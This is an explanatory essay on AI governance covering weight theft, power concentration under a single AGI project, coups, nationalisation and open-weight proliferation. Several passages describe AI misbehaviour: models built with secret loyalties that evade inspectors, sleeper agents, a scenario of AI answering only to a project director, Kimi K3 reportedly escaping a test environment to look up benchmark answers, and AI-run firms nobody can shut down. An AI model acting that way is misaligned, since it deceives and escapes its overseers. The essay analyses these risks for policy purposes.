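A majority vote among five developers is less likely than a single actor to allow a harmful release or block a good one. If the five merged into a project with a single chief, the risk of a harmful release would fall from 58 to 16 per cent, but a majority vote that used all five opinions could lower it to 3 per cent. These figures assume that the five judge independently, and people who work for the same employer and read the same internal reports may not. Requiring unanimity has the opposite drawback, because the most pessimistic member can block a good decision. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example, and an international AI project could have the same problem if every member government held a veto.

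Actors can also adopt such rules without merging. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the research. Even actors who can't communicate can set themselves a higher bar, to allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, each actor should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four.

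A national project would solve this problem only within its own country. If every developer deferred to its own government, the government with the most favourable view of a release would be the most likely to allow it.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour restraint, since people who defied their contemporaries were responsible for a good deal of progress. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have kept quiet if he had deferred to the others who had access to them. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people in the past may have been far too deferential for other reasons, so the curse happened to push them in the right direction.

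How much the objection matters for AI depends on what the actor wants to release. A developer that holds back a useful model can still release it later, but it can't recall weights it has already published. Ellsberg's case is a better argument for letting employees disclose a project's misconduct than for letting any one developer release a dangerous capability.

### Stealing a model

A thief can undo a careful decision not to release a model. Theft also increases the number of actors who could cause a disaster, even if there are few developers, and the thief has no reason to keep the developer's safeguards.

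*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 30 experts to list 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the site. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
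|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login and regular updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only; security reviews by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
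| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach security level 5 (SL5), and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, gives developers more detailed requirements to aim for, but building data centres that meet them is much more work.

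Merging several projects would remove some opportunities for attack. Each separate project has its own login systems, configuration errors and copies of the weights, and a thief who would accept any frontier model can target the least protected project. Suppose a concentrated attack on one merged project had a 50 per cent chance of success, while an attacker who divided its effort among three projects had a 33 per cent chance against each. The chance of stealing at least one model would be 70 per cent with three projects. This comparison somewhat overstates the risk of having three projects, because the easiest model to steal may not be the best one.

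Other ways to steal the weights depend on the total number of people and buildings. An attacker can bribe or blackmail employees, plant a job applicant, or get at equipment in a poorly guarded office. A merger reduces these risks only if the new project employs fewer people or gives fewer of them access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

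The case for state protection is that few people have experience of defending systems against foreign intelligence services, and a government could concentrate them on one project, vet the staff and guard the sites. But governments have a mixed record of protecting their own secrets, and RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Joshua Rudd, the head of the US National Security Agency, told senators that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours in a demonstration. Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do. With help from Mythos, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in the whole of 2025.

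A single project would also need better protection, because it would be a more tempting target for theft and sabotage. Level 4 security is meant to stop operations that the most capable states can mount more than a hundred times a year, while level 5 is meant to stop their rare top-priority operations. Level 4 might be enough for one company among several, but the only western project would be an obvious target for a top-priority attack and would need level 5. Some of the stricter measures could take years to put in place, so announcing a merger might provoke an attack before the defences were ready. This argument is weaker if rival states already treat leading companies as top-priority targets.

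Forethought expects a merger's stronger defences to prevent theft by weaker groups more reliably than theft by China, which would have the skill and motive to keep trying.

Forethought's main objection to the security argument is that the US government could protect several projects to the same standard. It could supply the protection itself, or set strict rules and leave companies to pay for meeting them, which they might well do given how much AGI would be worth. Research might also make strong security cheaper. Hadshar and Davidson admit that they are not security experts, but there is a precedent at the lower levels, since RAND's level 3 draws on standards that the US Defense Department uses for its many contractors. The objection is less convincing at level 5, because the government would have to spread scarce specialists across several projects. As a compromise, the companies could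 keep their weights in a few shared, heavily guarded data centres, though a breach there could expose all the companies' weights.

Thieves may also want the techniques that developers use to build better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways these could leak. RAND considers them far harder to contain than weights, because a developer can gather weights in one place, while techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can give away some techniques in a short conversation. A merger would bring the companies' best techniques together, so one disloyal employee might be able to pass on more than anyone at a single company knows today. The project could limit the damage by telling each team only what it needs to know, but its staff would then find it harder to spot each other's mistakes.

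## How a single project concentrates power

The secrecy that protects a project from theft also hides it from people who might object to what it is doing. This is less of a problem when several developers understand one another's work. If there is only one developer, most of the people who could recognise its misconduct work for it, and the government that should restrain it has probably become its partner.

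### From several developers to one

A merged project starts with the computing power, staff and techniques of every company that joined it. It would probably also have to absorb friendly developers and block hostile ones to remain the only project, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests. The project, or the government behind it, would then decide what everyone else may build, and no competing company has that authority.

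Outsiders would also lose access to the best systems, because the project could withhold them without losing customers to a competitor. Forethought stresses that this would be a serious loss. A legislature or newspaper that wanted to challenge the project would have much weaker tools for analysis and planning than the project had.

Access to frontier models can narrow without AI projects merging. *Locked Down*, by AI policy writer Anton Leicht, describes how American officials have considered limiting these models to trusted partners and moving control of AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. In his account, officials are improvising rather than acting out of malice. They often reverse half of what they did, but some of the new control usually remains.

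With no rivals to expose misconduct, the task would fall to academics and the project's own staff. Academics may be willing, but without access to comparable models their knowledge soon goes out of date. The staff know the most, but after a merger they also have the most to lose, because a researcher who resigns in protest has no other frontier developer to join.

Finally, a single project would develop closer ties with the executive. Forethought expects any AGI developer to work closely with the US government, but a single project could have the president's attention to itself, whereas five companies would have to share it. The project would gain some of the state's resources, and the president would gain a source of advice and power that Congress could not match. Each would also have less reason to expose the other's misconduct.

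A president could seek personal control of a single project. Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, argues that President Trump, who calls AI "superior intelligence", presents himself as its indispensable guardian. This interprets Trump's language and doesn't show that he controls any developer's models. But the US government has already used emergency powers against developers, and with a single project, a president with such ambitions would have only one organisation to control.

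### The people who can refuse

The most extreme result would be a seizure of power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, delay or warn others. AI that could do all their jobs and obeyed one leader would remove that restraint.

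The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. For illustration, suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The probability that nobody does is 0.98^200, or less than 2 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that probability rises to about 90 per cent.

A million copies of one model would not restore the protection, because if one copy is willing to help, the others probably are too. The same uniformity could also prevent a coup. If developers reliably trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, every copy would refuse, whereas no general can guarantee that every soldier would. So it matters a great deal who decides how the model should behave, and whether anyone can check.

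Forethought's coup report describes how leaders could end up with obedient AI before anyone had planned a coup. A company might train its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction because managers thought stricter ethical rules would slow the work. During a crisis, an army might deploy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. A popular president might replace civil servants with systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks.

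Established democracies rarely have military coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Elsewhere, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, as long as the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An army might therefore be at risk well before it had replaced all its soldiers.

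Automation would also make a coup harder to reverse. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could even replace the allies who had helped in the coup. A government that drew most of its revenue from an AI project would also depend less on prosperous taxpayers. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or mineral revenue become less accountable to their citizens.

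### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve the law or its users while covertly advancing the interests of a particular person or group. A chief executive could order an obedient AI workforce to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would help design their successors and could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army could eventually buy systems that contain it. Careful testing when the army buys them might be too late, because the compromised models could already have prepared their successors to pass.

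Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them, which shows that part of this is possible. It would be much harder to preserve a loyalty through several generations of models and keep expert inspectors from finding it. A single project would make this easier, though, because nobody outside it would have comparable systems to help with the inspection.

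Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in 2030 a single project's AI could do as much work as somewhere between 5 million and 50 billion people, if AI by then matched human performance for the same amount of computation. About 20 million people worldwide work full-time in research and development, so the project's workforce would be between a quarter of that size and 2,500 times that size. Davidson and colleagues' more dramatic predictions, such as one project doing more military research in months than everyone else does in a decade, depend on the higher figures.

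A small group with such a workforce could hack into an army's robots, or secretly design and manufacture its own weapons. Even without automated weapons, it could use the systems to plan election campaigns, find gaps in constitutional safeguards, or persuade officers that a coup had already succeeded. Exclusive access would also make it easier to create secret loyalties, because nobody else would have the skill to find them.

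In one of the report's invented scenarios, the director of a national project replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him. Fearing that defence officials will misuse the technology, he has all future systems made secretly loyal to him, and the army deploys them without knowing about this loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the director sends robots to surround the White House. He believes he has good reasons for his actions until almost the end of the scenario.

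The argument is about systems far more capable than those of 2025, and the scenarios don't establish how likely a coup is. Forethought considers the risk serious even with several similar companies, but significantly higher with a single project.

### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI could come to rule the world without intending to. It assumes that developers can make AI follow the aims they choose. The project must then decide whose instructions, or which written principles, its AGI will follow. The obvious choice is to give the project's own board the final say, including the power to change the principles. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough to soon produce superintelligence, the board may control something that no other government can resist.

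Such a project might automate nearly all of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. Whether to share its power, for example by publishing the weights, would be the project's choice. In this sense, Forethought calls it a de facto world government.

Whether this happens depends partly on how fast AI improves once it can do its own research. Suppose a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If capabilities grow by half each year, on some suitable measure, its systems are about 22 per cent better than the rival's. If they grow a hundredfold each year, its systems are ten times as good. The growth also has to last long enough for the gap to matter outside the laboratory, and the project has to sustain it without much help. If the project still needed foreign chips or machinery, other countries could withhold them.

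Nobody knows whether these conditions will hold. Forethought says the evidence cannot rule out very fast, sustained and concentrated growth, which is a reason to prepare for it but is much weaker than a forecast. Rivals may catch up, and factories and laboratories may take years to use what the AI designs.

Forethought thinks a private company is the type of project least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more force and can seize the company once the danger is clear. A national project has no government above it, though other countries could threaten to go to war or cut off chip-making equipment unless it shared the model weights. An alliance of countries would be the hardest to stop, since it might include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer powerful countries outside.

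Forethought likes a private project least, because its chief executive could become a dictator. But the alliance of democracies that MacAskill prefers is the arrangement most likely to acquire world power. If the risk of a runaway lead is small, better governance might not justify making the project more powerful.

### Deudney and Singh's constitutional argument

A constitution limits power by ensuring that people who abuse it meet resistance. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay by the political scientist Andy Hall, traces the idea to Polybius, a Greek scholar of the second century BC. Polybius thought the Roman Republic was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each check the others, not just because Romans were virtuous.

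The political scientist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh asked in a 2024 essay whether a constitution could limit superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, draws on their argument. Liberal democracy grew out of a republican tradition that protected the public by limiting despotic power. Superintelligence would create a source of power so great that it is hard to believe any limits would work. If none did, the best people could hope for would be an enlightened despot.

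In republican thought, people are unfree if they live at someone else's mercy, even when that person treats them well. It would therefore make little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship had built transformative AI if nobody could afterwards resist whoever controlled it.

Katzke and Futerman use this point against people who want America to race to protect democracy from China. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage over other states. But the few people in control of it would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and everyone else in America. A racing project would also work quickly and in secret, with no public say in what it built.

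This is the strongest argument against a national project whose purpose is to dominate rivals, because it relies on a premise the project's supporters already accept. It is less effective against a project that expects only a modest lead, because existing institutions might still control it. The argument also does little to support an unregulated race between companies. In his wider theory, Deudney seeks an order between hierarchy and anarchy, in which powerful actors restrain one another. Having several developers does not create that order if nothing restrains them.

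### Checks that need someone to enforce them

Supporters of a single project can reply that democracies already control dangerous monopolies, including their armies. Congress could fund the project one year at a time, courts could review its conduct, and independent auditors could inspect its models. Forethought suggests that the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. The law could also forbid the project from lobbying, advertising or investing in the media.

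Forethought replies that a competing company must sell access to stay in business, while a single project would do so only because a policy required it, and governments can reverse policies. Its coup report is more optimistic about safeguards, for three reasons. Some safeguards, such as the terms on which a company supplies AI to a government, can't be removed without another party's consent. Others benefit powerful people who would fight to keep them. Even removable safeguards could prevent a good share of attempts, because many people who might seize power given the chance would not spend years working to create that chance.

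That reasoning works best while the project still needs other people. A court's ruling has force because officials and police carry it out, and a legislature can cut off money that a project cannot earn elsewhere. The table shows what might remain of four common checks once AI has replaced the project's staff and many of the state's employees.

| Check | What gives it force today | What could still give it force later |
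|---|---|---|
| Court rulings | Officials, police and soldiers who obey the courts | Police and military AI that refuses unlawful orders and that the project cannot retrain alone |
| Budgets and laws | The project's need for public money and legal permission | Someone else's control of chips or electricity that the project cannot replace |
| Audits | Regulators who can act on the findings | Outsiders with capable AI of their own and the means to stop the project |
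| A duty to sell access | Penalties, and the project's need for revenue | Weights and defences that customers already hold |

The last row shows why the form of access matters. The project can cut off customers who use a model on its computers as soon as it decides to ignore the law. Customers who have a copy of the weights keep whatever power the model gives them, at least until newer models overtake it, but such copies also spread dangerous capabilities.

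Passing more laws would therefore not be enough. *Liberty by Design* argues that an executive with superintelligence would be too strong to control unless oversight and enforcement also improved, and that the overseers would need AI themselves. That AI would have to come from an independent source, because an auditor who relied on the project's own model to look for secret loyalties could not trust the results.

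The AI itself might limit the concentration of power by refusing to help. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells them not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, takes this commitment seriously but doubts that corporate ethics will survive commercial pressure. Governments may apply pressure too. The Institute for Law & AI notes that such documents shape how models behave because companies use them in training, and expects this to make the documents a target for regulators. If a government controlled the only project, it would have only one such document to rewrite.

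Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent projects and that no one person be able to command enough of it to stage a coup. A single national project could follow the second recommendation but not the first. Having several suppliers is probably the hardest check to replace, because it doesn't rely on any one project's good behaviour. If one supplier's systems turn out to have a secret loyalty, other systems can still oppose them.

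### Power that nobody elected

Competing companies concentrate power too. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) argues that a few private firms are setting the rules for a technology that citizens will use to read, deliberate and decide, and that citizens have no say in those rules and no way to leave. Customers can easily switch chatbots, but doing so gives them little influence over rules that all the large companies share.

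The founders of these companies have worried about one another's power. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI urged Elon Musk to reject a structure that would have let him "become a dictator if you chose to", according to another version of Hall's essay in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Competition from other companies does not prevent a founder from dominating their own company, and if that company gets far enough ahead, competition may not prevent the founder from dominating more than the company.

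Economic power could become dangerous without a coup. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores the tail risk (an unlikely but very damaging outcome) that AGI concentrates the world economy enough to break democratic and egalitarian institutions. This could happen with three owners as well as with one, if most other people lost their bargaining power when they lost their jobs.

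Company executives and a president who controls a national project are both hard to hold to account. Voters can dismiss the president, unless the project helps the president stay in office. They have no such power over a chief executive, but their government can tax, regulate or break up the company. Competition between companies has the advantage while the state is stronger than each company and willing to act against it, but loses most of this advantage if the companies capture the state or one of them becomes more powerful than it.

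### The 2026 dispute over nationalisation

In 2026, ownership of AI became an ordinary issue in American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. Press reports said that senior Trump administration officials had held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about the government taking shares or a portion of the profits.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns companies outright, and a "soft" kind that includes shareholdings and profit-sharing. Thierer argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try them. A government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and political judgement would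 replace experiment. Thierer prefers broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman would go much further than Sanders. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for the public to seize the companies under the Defense Production Act without compensating their owners. Ackerman regards the matter as a "sovereignty question". Some of the industry's own researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and people outside the companies can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to raise share prices. Ackerman thinks a handful of rich owners should not make decisions about such risks for everybody else.

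Ackerman's argument is about who owns the companies, so it would apply equally to one company or to ten. The state could seize ten companies and keep them apart, with separate staff, models and computers. However, the proposed method of seizure, the Defense Production Act, gives power to the president, so it could put the companies in one person's hands before Congress had decided how the public should control them. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. Public ownership would not by itself let outsiders see what the developers were doing, since a secret national project might disclose less than the companies do now.

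Thierer combines two arguments, one about the number of developers and one about who owns them. The first is that markets help discover what works. This is an argument for having many developers, so it counts against a private monopoly as much as a public one, and much less against a government that holds shares in several competing companies and leaves them alone. The second is that officials directing the companies would pick favourites, a worry that would remain however many companies there were.

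Even with several companies, shared ownership could weaken competition. A government with half the shares in every large AI company would profit from the industry as a whole, so it would gain little when one company took customers from another, and it might regulate all of them more gently. Five companies with the same powerful shareholder could therefore compete less than five with separate owners. Sanders's proposal would do most to spread power if the public's shares carried no right to direct the companies' work and someone other than the president voted them.

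## What happens when the technology spreads widely

Rival developers can check one another only if each has capable systems. Distributing power therefore requires spreading the technology, and some of the people who get it will misuse it. A single project might prevent this misuse, but only while it could stop everyone else from catching up.

### How long a monopoly could last

The lag between closed models and open-weight ones is a rough measure of how fast others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares their scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the lag was 177 days.

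Other measurements give longer gaps. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026, and its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

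All these gaps arose while the leaders were selling access to their models. This access lets rivals study a model and train their own on its answers, which is called distillation. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a closed developer jumps ahead, and others then work out what it did and copy it. A single project that kept its best systems to itself would be harder to copy, so its lead could last longer. Raschka points out that leading developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their lead may already be larger than the measured gaps. However, a project with a monopoly could lose it suddenly if someone stole its model weights.

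Falling costs also work against a monopoly, but the effect depends on which cost is falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of running AI at a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

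When a model's weights are published, lower running costs let more ordinary people use it. In 2025 the best open models that fitted on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If a monopolist keeps its weights private, however, it still decides who may use its model, however little the model costs to run, and a rival has to train its own to break the monopoly.

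The computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level is falling at a similar speed, though the estimates are much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate of about twentyfold, within a range of twofold to two-hundredfold.

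Chips are improving too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that each dollar spent on them buys 49 per cent more performance every year. Combining this with Epoch AI's guess about training gives the cost of matching a model that takes $1 billion to train today:

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $336 million | $113 million |
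| Tenfold (best guess) | $67 million | $4.5 million |
| Fiftyfold | $13 million | $180,000 |

The range is wide because developers rarely reveal how much computing power they used, and because benchmarks soon become too easy to measure progress. Some of the saving comes from distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it copied for about 3 per cent of the computing power. A rival that couldn't use the monopolist's model would miss out on this saving, so its costs would probably fall more slowly than the middle row suggests.

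Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A rich enough project might therefore have the best model for many years, but it couldn't count on being the only one with a particular ability for more than a year or two. Its lead would do little to stop terrorists from using AI to make a virus if a model a year behind the best was good enough to help them.

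So a lasting monopoly needs more than a head start. The project or the government behind it would also have to control who gets advanced chips, or forbid rivals from training such models.

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Some chips still get past the controls. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips. Controls may also encourage companies to release their models openly. That same month, Moonshot had so little computing power to spare that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights would help Moonshot compete by letting other organisations run K3 on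 their own machines.

A ban on dangerous models would have to tighten constantly. If the computing power needed for such a model falls tenfold a year, the limit on computing power must fall just as fast. Eventually the ban would restrict universities and ordinary businesses as well as AI companies, and it would have to be enforced in every country with enough chips.

### The case for letting it spread

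If the technology is going to spread anyway, preparing for that may be better than delaying it. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. Where defence is easy, people can protect themselves without submitting to a powerful ruler. Buterin gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped it keep a decentralised government. Modern defences include clean indoor air, better vaccines, and software that programmers can prove to be free of certain flaws.

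Buterin accepts some limits on access, but he would rather slow everyone down than give one group a monopoly. He put the chance of doom from AI at around 10 per cent, and in a 2025 follow-up essay he suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare two policies. Nonproliferation limits who can build or obtain powerful models. Resilience prepares society to prevent and recover from harm, whoever has the models. Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation is brittle because it fails if one capable developer evades it, and falling costs keep adding potential developers. They argue that it also leaves everyone dependent on a few models, so one flaw or break-in could affect everyone.

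They would put most defences close to the target of an attack. An accountant and a fraudster can both ask a model for the same polite email about an unpaid invoice, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. Defenders need good tools for this work, and open-weight models are one source. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model to investigate the break-in of July 2026.

The effects of wide access depend heavily on how long society has to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Defenders could then improve their methods as each new kind of attack appeared. But if a new model suddenly made a devastating attack easy, defenders might have no chance to learn from small attacks first.

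### The case for keeping some capabilities scarce

Bostrom examines that possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been white, for helpful technologies, or grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if one person could have made nuclear weapons from ordinary materials.

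Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and states can't reliably solve their most serious common problems. Among billions of people, a few would cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom claims only that nobody can rule the hypothesis out, not that it is true.

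The risk of catastrophe in such a world depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose 10 million people could make a weapon of this kind and one in a million wanted to. There would be ten attackers, and if each had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 65 per cent. If only 1,000 people could make it, there would probably be no attackers.

Bostrom's remedies are also dangerous. If one person could destroy a city with a home-made device, governments might have to watch everybody nearly all the time, and countries that refused would endanger the rest. A state with those powers could become a permanent tyranny. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to control dangerous technology, but also to look hard for defences that would make such control unnecessary.

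Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a narrower policy of keeping the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models. It combines this with deterrence between states, and cites as a precedent the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both worked to stop nuclear weapons from spreading even though they were enemies. Several rival developers could follow such a policy without merging, as long as none of them published a dangerous model.

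The nuclear comparison works better for chips than for models. Enriching uranium is hard and, unlike reaching a given level of AI capability, does not become ten times cheaper every year. Nonproliferation may therefore give defenders time but not lasting safety, and its value would depend on how they used that time.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

The two camps rely on different examples. Resilience is easiest to imagine in computer security, where a defender can fix the flaw an attacker would exploit. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more, the advantage may go to attackers at first and to defenders later.

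Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently have a probability q of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone finds, which number 100 × q × (1 − q) on average. This average rises from 9 when q is 10 per cent to 25 at 50 per cent, then falls to 9 at 90 per cent and about 1 at 99 per cent. Very capable AI could therefore make software safer if both sides have it. But if the attacker finds 90 per cent of the flaws and the defender still finds only 10 per cent, the attacker can use 81 on average.

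The calculation assumes that fixes take effect at once. In practice they take time to reach users, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI reports that the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Browsers update themselves within days or weeks, but hospitals and power stations may use old equipment for years. Wide access to AI therefore helps defenders much more if they can repair their systems quickly.

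Resilience to biological weapons is harder to achieve, because human bodies can't be updated like software. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but testing took until December and manufacturing enough for the whole world took much longer. AI might speed up vaccine design without greatly shortening the trials that check whether a vaccine is safe and reliable, standards an attacker's weapon doesn't have to meet.

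Attackers still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, which would hinder even an attacker who had a capable model. The air filters that Buterin favours would work even against an unknown virus, but only in buildings that had installed them before the attack. Until such defences are common, there is a good case for wide access to AI that finds software flaws, and a much weaker one for publishing a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

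### Publishing a model without its hacking data

A developer can try to make that distinction within a single model, as Moonshot did in October 2026 when it prepared to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Its predecessor had seemed less dangerous. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivalled American models on important benchmarks. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 per cent in hacking tests by British and American government institutes, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models. A model can evidently be close to the frontier in general but well behind it in a dangerous skill.

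Further training unintentionally closed much of that gap. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and then tested whether the model could turn recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into working attacks.

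| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Hacking draws on the same skills as programming, so a developer probably can't remove much more hacking ability without making the model worse at programming. The released model was still strong at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent.

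AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to the article, K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. That gives defenders time to use the closed models first, but the level of hacking ability Moonshot permits rises whenever closed models improve. People who download the weights can also train the missing skills back in, and Moonshot can't recall their copies. The inability to recall copies also matters for accidents. According to Constantin, K3 escaped a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online.

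Removing data may work better for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data of small models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted extensive attempts to train the knowledge back in. But they could still use such information when a user supplied it, so filtering would hinder a novice more than an expert.

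### Losing control without an attacker

Wide access could also go wrong even if nobody misused the technology. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which no single system seizes power. In one, companies replace their managers with AI because automated firms are faster and cheaper. These firms increasingly trade with one another, and people understand less and less of what they do. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' aims are harmful, the firms supply so many basic needs that nobody can shut them down. Eventually the firms use up resources that people, but not machines, need to survive.

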